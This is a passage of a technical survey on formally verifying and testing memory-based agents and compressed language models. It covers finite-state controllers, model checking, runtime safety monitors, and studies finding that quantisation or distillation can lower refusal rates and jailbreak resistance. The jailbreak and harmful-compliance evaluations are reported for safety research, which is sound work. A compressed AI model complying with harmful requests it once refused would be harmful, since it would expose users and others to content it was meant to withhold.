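Most of the methods so far need a policy that reacts only to the current state, but many agents also react to the past. A robot may remember which corridors it has tried, and an agent built on a language model rereads its conversation before every action. (A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.)

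### Why memory breaks the Markov chain

Suppose the delivery robot stops at a crossing, waits there for one step and then drives on. Its position is the same at both moments, but its probability of driving on is 0 at the first and 1 at the second. An engineer who counts transitions finds that the robot leaves in half of the steps that start at the crossing, and so sets the probability of leaving to 0.5. In the resulting chain, the robot leaves within one step with probability 0.5 and within two steps with probability 0.75, but the real probabilities are 0 and 1. No other single value would correct both errors, because the robot's next move depends on whether it has already waited, and the state includes only its position.

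A robot that sees only part of the state avoids this problem if it reacts only to its current observation and that observation depends only on the state. Its action probabilities then depend only on the state too, so it induces an ordinary chain. But such a robot may be unable to do its job. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, give an example with three states that look identical to the agent. A controller that always goes up reaches the goal with probability 1/3. One that alternates between up and down reaches it with probability at least 0.9, but alternating takes memory. This is why agents in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), where observations are limited in this way, usually have memory.

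The observations alone don't form a Markov chain either, because the next observation depends on which of the three look-alike states the agent is in.

### Pairing the environment with the memory

The remedy is to count the memory as part of the state. A *finite-state controller* has a finite set N of memory nodes, a rule δ(a | n, z) for choosing action a in node n on observation z, and a rule η(n′ | n, z) for moving to the next node. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the chain on pairs of environment state and memory node as

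P((s, n), (s′, n′)) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · P(s, a, s′),

where z is the observation in state s. Everything on the right depends only on s and n, so the pairs form a Markov chain. The robot at the crossing now has two states there, "just arrived" and "ready to go", and leaves only from the second.

All the results for finite chains apply to these pairs, provided the labels describe only the environment. If the labels also included the memory nodes, two agents that organise their memories differently could never match. With environment labels, bisimulation merges any memories that make no difference to what happens. If the robot also counts its deliveries up to 100 but never acts on the count, it has 100 times as many pairs but the same quotient. A compressed agent with far less memory can therefore be exactly bisimilar to the original.

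The number of pairs is the number of environment states times the number of memory nodes, which is manageable for a few nodes. But a recurrent neural network, the usual kind of policy with memory, stores its past in a *hidden state*, a vector of real numbers that it updates at each step, so the pairs form a continuous space. The finite abstraction by cells doesn't cover this case, because it needs noisy transitions and the hidden state updates deterministically. Listing only the hidden states that occur doesn't help much, since each history of observations can produce a different one. With 22 possible observations, there are up to 22¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁴, histories of 100 steps.

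A language model's memory is its context, the text it reads before writing the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full contexts. This number is finite, so the theorems about finite chains hold, but no algorithm can list the states. If the agent also keeps notes in files, the files are part of the state too. As long as no old text drops out, the context only grows and never repeats within a run, so an engineer can't estimate a context's transition probabilities by waiting for the agent to return to it.

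The earlier n-step bound does not require a finite model. Its coupling argument compares two agents only while their runs are identical, so both have the same history whenever they are compared. The bound therefore holds if their action probabilities differ by at most ε in total variation after every history. For a language model, each token is a step. To guarantee that the probability of a safety violation differs by less than 0.01 over 1,000 tokens, the bound requires an ε of about 0.00001.

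### Finite controllers from recurrent networks

Instead of analysing the hidden state directly, Carr and colleagues extract a finite-state controller from the network:

1. Insert a small extra network that encodes the hidden state as B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3ᴮ memory nodes.
2. Run the modified network in the POMDP and record which node follows which, for each action and observation.
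3. Build a controller from these records, pair it with the POMDP and check the property with a model checker.
4. If the property fails, look at the controller's choices in the states that cause the failure. If they are close to random, train the network further on those states. If they are decisive, allow more memory nodes.

In the largest test, an agent had to reach a target without hitting fixed or moving obstacles in an environment with 160,000 states. A controller with nine memory nodes succeeded with probability 0.98. PRISM's own POMDP solver ran out of memory on a version with 625 states.

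The figure of 0.98 is exact for the controller in this model, but it doesn't apply to the network, because rounding changes the network's behaviour and the second step records only what happens in a sample of runs. Extraction is another form of distillation, and the guarantee covers the student, which here is the controller. That is enough if the engineer deploys the controller and discards the network.

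Hudák and colleagues trained recurrent policies by reinforcement learning, extracted controllers from them in two ways, and measured how much performance was lost. One method, Alergia, learns automata from recorded runs. It starts with a tree of all recorded histories and merges two histories if a statistical test finds no difference in the actions that follow. The other method trains a second network whose memory has a fixed number of nodes, then extracts the controller from it. The table gives the probability of reaching the target in three tasks, averaged over repeated training runs.

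| Task | Environment states | Recurrent network (simulated) | Controller from Alergia | Controller with three nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The losses are small by the standards of reinforcement learning but not by those of safety. In the first task, the network almost never failed in simulation, while the controllers fail in one or two runs out of a hundred. The network's failure rate is itself an estimate from 512 simulated runs. Even if all 512 succeeded, an engineer could be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below 0.6%.

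With unlimited data, Alergia recovers the network's behaviour exactly, but only if some finite controller can reproduce that behaviour, and that isn't always a safe assumption. In harder tasks, where one policy had to work in thousands of variants of an environment, the gap sometimes widened as the network improved. The gap closed when Hudák and colleagues let the second network keep a continuous memory, so the cause was the limit on memory rather than poor training.

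### Language-model agents that start afresh at each step

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. However, several papers have turned parts of a language model's behaviour into Markov chains small enough for a model checker. These papers differ mainly in what they treat as a state.

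The simplest choice is to give the agent no memory. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), the states are those of a known MDP. A program describes the current state in a new prompt, the language model replies with an action, and the MDP supplies the transition probabilities. A fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The tool explores only states the agent can reach, and Storm then computes the probability of failure.

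One task is to cross a frozen lake, a 4-by-4 grid where the agent slips sideways two thirds of the time. Four of the five language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never falls in, but it never reaches the goal either, because its chain has only four states and the shortest route passes through seven squares. All five were small models running on an ordinary computer, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

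The result is exact for an agent that gets a fresh prompt at each step and always uses that seed. The same conditions make it easy to compare a language model with its compressed version. An engineer can build both chains and run partition refinement on them, since the largest chain in the experiments had only 691 states. Querying the models is the slow part, and one small reasoning model took more than four hours on the frozen lake. But neither chain describes a deployed agent that keeps its conversation from one step to the next.

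### Chains of generated text

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), by contrast, each state is the entire text so far, and the transitions are the model's own token probabilities. This makes the Markov property exact, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The tool therefore keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, until they cover a share α of the probability or there are k of them. All other continuations go to a terminal state.

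With α = 0.8 and k = 15, generating five tokens with Mistral 7B from the prompt "The player won because" produced a chain of about 260,000 states. The probability that the text leaned towards male terms was 0.0365. Building and checking the chain took more than 13 hours.

Such a number is only a lower bound on the true probability, because the terminal states hide what would have happened next. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chain keeps at least αᴸ of the probability over L tokens, unless the limit k lowers that share. Here αᴸ is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the true value could be between 0.0365 and about 0.71.

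This can undermine comparisons between models. With α = 0.9 and the first words of *Lolita* as the prompt, Gemma 7B closely reproduced the original with probability 0.33 and Gemma 2B with probability 0.06. Up to 0.41 of the probability is missing from each chain, so the true probability is between 0.33 and 0.74 for Gemma 7B and between 0.06 and 0.47 for Gemma 2B. These ranges overlap, so the calculation doesn't prove which model is more likely to copy the book. Limiting the missing probability to 0.01 requires an α of 0.998 for five tokens and 0.99999 for a thousand.

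Kapoor and colleagues use the same construction to measure how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. A second language model labels each finished text as harmful or harmless. Four models refused all 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely token, yet their probability of a harmful continuation ranged from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.211 for Mistral 7B. A test that checks only whether a compressed model still refuses could miss a hundredfold difference like this. The difference matters only if the deployed model samples its tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one.

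The trees in these experiments were small, with two tokens per step and eight steps in the settings given, so these figures aren't bounds on the harm from full answers. They have some predictive value, though. Kapoor and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model, and the rank correlation between the computed probability and the observed rate of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73.

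Both kinds of text chain cover a single reply. An agent that calls tools also receives their results as text, so its chain would need a probability for every possible result.

### Chains over predicates

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) models whole tasks by keeping only a few facts about each moment. Experts choose yes-or-no predicates, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. A state is a combination of answers, so three predicates give at most eight states. The transition probabilities come from counts in 30 recorded runs, plus one imaginary observation of every transition the experts consider possible. PRISM then computes, for each state, the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, and a monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

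The table shows results for household tasks. The agent either stops at once or gets a new prompt that explains the risk.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| New prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving system. Some traffic rules have deadlines. For example, when the light turns green and the road is clear, the car must start within 100 control cycles. The predicates don't record how long the car has waited, so the method pairs each state with a countdown that has 103 possible values, including "idle" and "violated". This is the same product as before, except that the memory belongs to the rule, not the agent. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without a false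 alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of the safe scenarios.

Rough probabilities can be good enough for a monitor but not for a certificate. Estimating the probability within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving models and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household models. An error of 0.1 is ten times a typical safety threshold of 0.01. These sample sizes also assume that the predicates capture everything in the past that affects the future, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

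### When two histories can share a state

A chain over predicates merges all histories for which every predicate has the same value. This grouping is a bisimulation only if any two histories in a group have the same labels and the same probability of moving to each group. Including the safety labels among the predicates ensures the first condition, but no choice of predicates guarantees the second.

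Suppose a household agent has left the kitchen with the stove on. In half of the runs, its context still contains a reminder to go back, and it returns with probability 0.9 at each step. In the other half, the reminder has dropped out of the context and the probability is 0.2. Absences last 1.1 steps on average with the reminder and 5 without it, so an engineer who counts transitions sees two returns in about 6.1 steps and estimates a return probability of 0.33 per step. In the resulting chain, the agent is still away after ten steps with probability 0.019. The true probability is 0.054, almost three times as high. Adding the predicate "the context contains the reminder" would fix the error, but more runs wouldn't, because the estimate is already what the counts converge to.

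To test a merge, an engineer can split the histories in one group by some earlier fact and compare how often each part moves to each group. A chi-squared test, the kind Hudák and colleagues use in Alergia, shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If it is, the merge isn't a bisimulation, and the fact used to split the group is a candidate for a new predicate. A few dozen absences would be enough to reveal the missing reminder, but distinguishing a probability of 0.10 from one of 0.11 takes about 15,000 visits from each part.

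A test that finds no difference proves much less, since there may be too little data or the engineer may have split the histories by the wrong fact. Alergia merges histories in this case, which is reasonable for learning a compact controller, but a certificate needs the opposite default. A cautious engineer would merge two histories only if the data show that their transition probabilities differ by at most ε. If that held for every pair in every group, the result would be an ε-bisimulation, and the usual bound over n steps would apply.

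Software agents allow a more direct test. In a simulator, an engineer can save the agent's context and the state of the environment, restart from that point many times, and compare the outcomes with those from another saved history. This gives independent samples from two exact histories, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of all possible histories.

### A distance between two runs of one agent

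Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, adapt the bisimulation distance to language-model agents without merging any histories. They start two independent runs of the same agent from a history h and add up how much the actions disagree:

U(h) = expected value of Σ γᵗ · d(aₜ, a′ₜ).

Another language model classifies each pair of actions. The disagreement d is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The experiments use a discount factor γ of 0.8.

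Unlike a bisimulation distance, U can be positive when it compares a state with itself. U compares independent runs, and independent runs of an agent that tosses a coin will soon disagree, so U measures how predictable an agent is. A bisimulation distance uses a coupling, which can keep two copies of a random agent together.

If U(h) is 0.1, the next actions in two runs contradict each other with probability at most 0.1, and at least 80% of the probability falls on one class of equivalent actions. But U doesn't use safety labels, so it doesn't bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. For example, an agent that always deletes its user's files has a U of 0. When Abichandani and colleagues trained agents to lower U, performance usually became more consistent, but on one task average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 because the agent failed more consistently.

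An engineer who compared one run of the original agent with one run of the compressed agent would learn little about safety. The method compares actions step by step, so it treats booking a hotel and then a flight as contradicting the opposite order, even though the outcome is the same. The discount also makes a contradiction at step 20 count for only about 0.01.

In practice, a neural network estimates U from recorded runs. Abichandani and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that the estimate's error is at most five times the sum of two worst-case errors, one from compressing the history and one from the judge. If the judge labels even one pair of equivalent actions contradictory, its worst-case error is 1 and the bound is at least 5, the largest value that U can take. In their check, the judge labelled 2.3% of pairs of identical tool calls contradictory.

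## What tests of compressed language models show

Most language-model agents have far too many states for the finite models in the previous section, so developers test compressed models instead, usually starting with quality. Compression methods are designed to keep a model's outputs close to the original's on average. Several studies from 2026 tested whether safety also stays the same when quality scores barely change, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

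### Quality scores and safety

Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, tested whether compressed models can repeat a written procedure. They put two made-up procedures in the prompt, each with ten ordered steps and a conditional eleventh, and asked the model for the steps of one. They counted a step in the answer as "invented" if it belonged to another procedure in the test.

They compressed three models by pruning and by low-rank factorisation, which replaces each weight matrix with a product of two thinner ones. They checked quality using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Teams commonly accept a compressed model if its perplexity is at most 1.15 times the original's.

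| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to the original | Extra invented steps per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.18 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, light | 1.09 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, heavier | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.29 | 0.07 |

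Only the Mistral model clearly passes the perplexity check and still invents steps. Kennedy and Kennedy also count Qwen3-8B, but its ratio of 1.17 is above their own limit. The more robust result is that, at similar perplexity, low-rank models invented steps while pruned models hardly did. However, the models only had to write a list, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do with an invented step during a long task.

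Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six models, including the baselines. In nine versions, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while text quality either improved or fell by at most 2. A tenth version came close to meeting both criteria. The worst case was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits with GPTQ, a popular method. Its quality score rose by 8 points and its refusal rate fell by 68. The nine included seven of the 11 versions made with GPTQ or AWQ, another 4-bit method.

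Milder quantisation preserved safety much better. In all 16 versions that used one of three formats with roughly 5 to 8 bits per weight, the refusal rate stayed within 3 points of the baseline. But no quality measure was a reliable warning sign across models. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, and each of the 36 pairs correlated positively in some models and negatively in others.

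*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared pruning, quantisation and distillation. Its safety score combines how well a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), refuses misuse, and avoids refusing harmless requests. The table gives this score as a percentage of the original model's.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning half the weights with Wanda | 101 | 77 |
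| Pruning half the weights with SparseGPT | 101 | 78 |
| 4-bit quantisation with AWQ | 98 | 93 |
| 4-bit quantisation with GPTQ | 84 | 87 |
| 8-bit quantisation with SmoothQuant | 102 | 96 |
| Distillation (two students for Llama, one for Qwen) | 84 and 86 | 72 |

Pruning with Wanda left Llama's safety score intact but cut its reasoning score to 40% of the original. On Qwen, the same method kept 79% of the reasoning score but lost almost a quarter of the safety score. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but this evidence does not justify using performance as a safety check.

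Distillation can also weaken safety behaviour the student had already learned. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three larger models into smaller ones, using only harmless instructions. Before distillation, the Gemma student complied with 16% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. This rose to 51% when the training data used the special chat format, and to 19% when it didn't. For the Qwen student, on another benchmark, the rate rose from 18% to 31% with the format and stayed at 18% without it. These figures compare each student with itself before distillation, so they don't measure how far it differs from its teacher.

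All these results come from single prompts. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used harmful tasks that take several steps and require tools, although they compressed the model's written reasoning, not its weights. One method, L1, raised Qwen3-8B's completion rate on these harmful tasks from 55.5% to 61.7%. It also lowered the share of safe answers to single harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%, even though accuracy on a multilingual test improved. Three other methods gave completion rates between 52.0% and 55.4% on the multi-step tasks, so shortening the reasoning doesn't always make an agent less safe.

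### Equal averages, different answers

A model's safety score can stay the same while its individual answers change. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small models 562 harmful requests and forced the first eight tokens of each reply to be compliant, which makes refusal harder. Quantising the models to 8 bits didn't significantly change how often they gave harmful replies, but it did change whether the reply was classified as harmful for 3% to 10% of the prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, about 25 replies became harmful and 32 stopped being harmful.

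The models always chose the most likely token, so each prompt had one fixed reply. For each of those 57 prompts, the probability of a harmful reply was therefore 0 in one version of the model and 1 in the other. This hardly matters if prompts arrive at random from the same source as the test prompts, but a great deal if an attacker can search for prompts on which the compressed model is weaker.

Quantising to 4 bits shifted some averages, but in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of the requests, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B showed no shift on that test, but on 400 jailbreak prompts with no forced start, its compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift on either test.

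To find out why, Kaya changed the weights at random by the same amount as the rounding did. The effects of these random changes averaged close to zero, while reversing the rounding errors reversed the direction of the estimated shift. The shifts therefore depend on the particular errors and not just on their size. Another 4-bit format shifted neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama-3.2-3B, and Kaya concludes that each quantised version needs its own comparison with the original.

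### Two measures of behavioural sameness

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) uses a guessing game to define when a student model behaves like its teacher. An examiner sends up to q prompts to either the teacher or the student, without being told which, and guesses which model is answering. The examiner's advantage is the difference between the probability of a correct guess and 1/2. The student counts as indistinguishable if no examiner in a chosen class, with limited computing power, has an advantage above ε.

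This definition can imply something about safety. Suppose that the teacher violates a safety rule with probability p and the student with a higher probability p′. An examiner who guesses "student" after seeing a violation, and "teacher" otherwise, is right with probability

½ · (1 − p) + ½ · p′ = ½ + (p′ − p)/2.

If the class includes this examiner, p′ − p is at most 2ε. The examiner may also choose each prompt in light of earlier replies, so it could play the part of the environment, sending observations and receiving actions. Indistinguishability would then limit the difference in the probability of any violation within q steps, and nobody would need a finite model of the agent. (The class would have to include an examiner that can simulate the environment, and the game would have to allow the prompts that this produces.)

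Hasan trained a Qwen and a Llama student on 4,000 replies from their teachers and tested them on 1,000 other prompts, with examiners that judged one prompt at a time. These experiments cannot certify the students, because any such examiner gives only a lower limit on the best possible advantage, and a certificate needs an upper limit. For the Llama student, one neural network guessed correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, but another was correct 54.5% of the time.

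For the Qwen student, the better network was right 59.8% of the time, an advantage of 0.098. Even if no examiner could do better, the student's and teacher's probabilities of a violation could differ by up to 0.196. In a separate test, another language model was given both replies and had to pick the teacher's. In the cases where it picked the same reply after their order was swapped, distillation lowered its advantage from 0.158 to 0.081. On about one prompt in eight, either the Qwen student or its teacher refused, but not both.

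Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, compare whole runs of agents that use tools. One of their measures compares the wording of replies. The other, *action graph similarity*, averages three scores for how agents act:

- whether they use the same optional tools
- whether they have similar habits, such as checking data before and after changing it
- whether they reuse the results of earlier tool calls in similar ways.

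Action graph similarity is meant to detect whether one model has learned from another. When Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 200 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to an unrelated model fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

A high score is weak evidence of safety, though. The score for tool choice leaves out every tool that all successful agents use. In a task about cancelling a flight, this removes the cancellation, which is the action most likely to do damage. The score for habits uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between rates and ignores their size. An agent that checks before and after every change therefore matches perfectly with one that makes both checks only a fifth of the time, provided neither retries failed calls. Conversely, two bisimilar agents can get a low score if they look up customers in different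 ways and the labels don't record the difference.

| Measure | What it compares | Average or worst case | What it implies about a temporal property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | All future behaviour | Every pair of related states | Every PCTL formula keeps its truth value |
| Indistinguishability, as defined | Up to q replies | Average over runs, worst case over examiners | A difference of at most 2ε within q steps, if the class includes the right examiner |
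| Indistinguishability, as tested | Replies to single prompts | Average over prompts, for a few examiners | Nothing |
| Action graph similarity | Whole runs | Average over tasks | Nothing |

### What a failure-free test can show

Tests can refute the claim that compression preserved a property. If the original agent provably never deletes a user's files, one run in which the compressed agent deletes them is enough. Refuting a bound on a probability takes more data, because an agent that meets a limit of 1% may still fail once in 100 runs. For example, Kaya's 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B began giving harmful replies to 68 prompts and stopped giving them to 33. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split.

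A test without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure probability. An agent that fails with probability p per run gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n (the *rule of three*). After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.001 per run. An agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day could still fail about ten times a day.

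Safety benchmarks are often smaller than this. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a perfect result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, provides. If the failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a perfect result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. But 520 prompts are plenty for detecting a failure rate of 1%.

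Two perfect results also don't show that the failure rate stayed the same. Suppose the original fails once in a million runs and the compressed agent once in 2,000. The compressed agent still has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this problem for fine-tuning. It proposes making failures more common by reversing the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's scores, then estimating the true rates from the failures that appear. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods for estimating rare failures don't guarantee accuracy, and aims to provide a guarantee.

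A direct comparison makes better use of the same 3,000 runs. An engineer can start both agents from the same situation with the same random numbers and compare the labels from each run. If all 3,000 pairs match, the rule of three limits the probability of a mismatch to 0.001. By the coupling argument for approximate matches, the probability of any condition on the labels then differs between the two agents by at most 0.001. Kaya's results suggest that language models would rarely pass, since even 8-bit quantisation changed some verdicts.

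Developers seldom state how much difference they would accept. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 17 published claims that compression had a negligible effect and found none that readers could check against a standard its author had set. Kaya did set a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction. That margin is reasonable for refusal rates near 20%, but it is five times as large as a failure-probability limit of 0.01.

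The limit of 0.001 also applies only to situations like those in the test. If 1% of real tasks are of a kind the test left out, and the agent fails at all of them, its true failure rate is at least 0.01. The runs must also be independent. When Kaya generated 100 replies a second time with the same model, each was identical to its first version, so running one prompt 3,000 times on such a model counts as a single run. For tasks with several steps, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates rest on modelling assumptions that audits don't test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the certified result.
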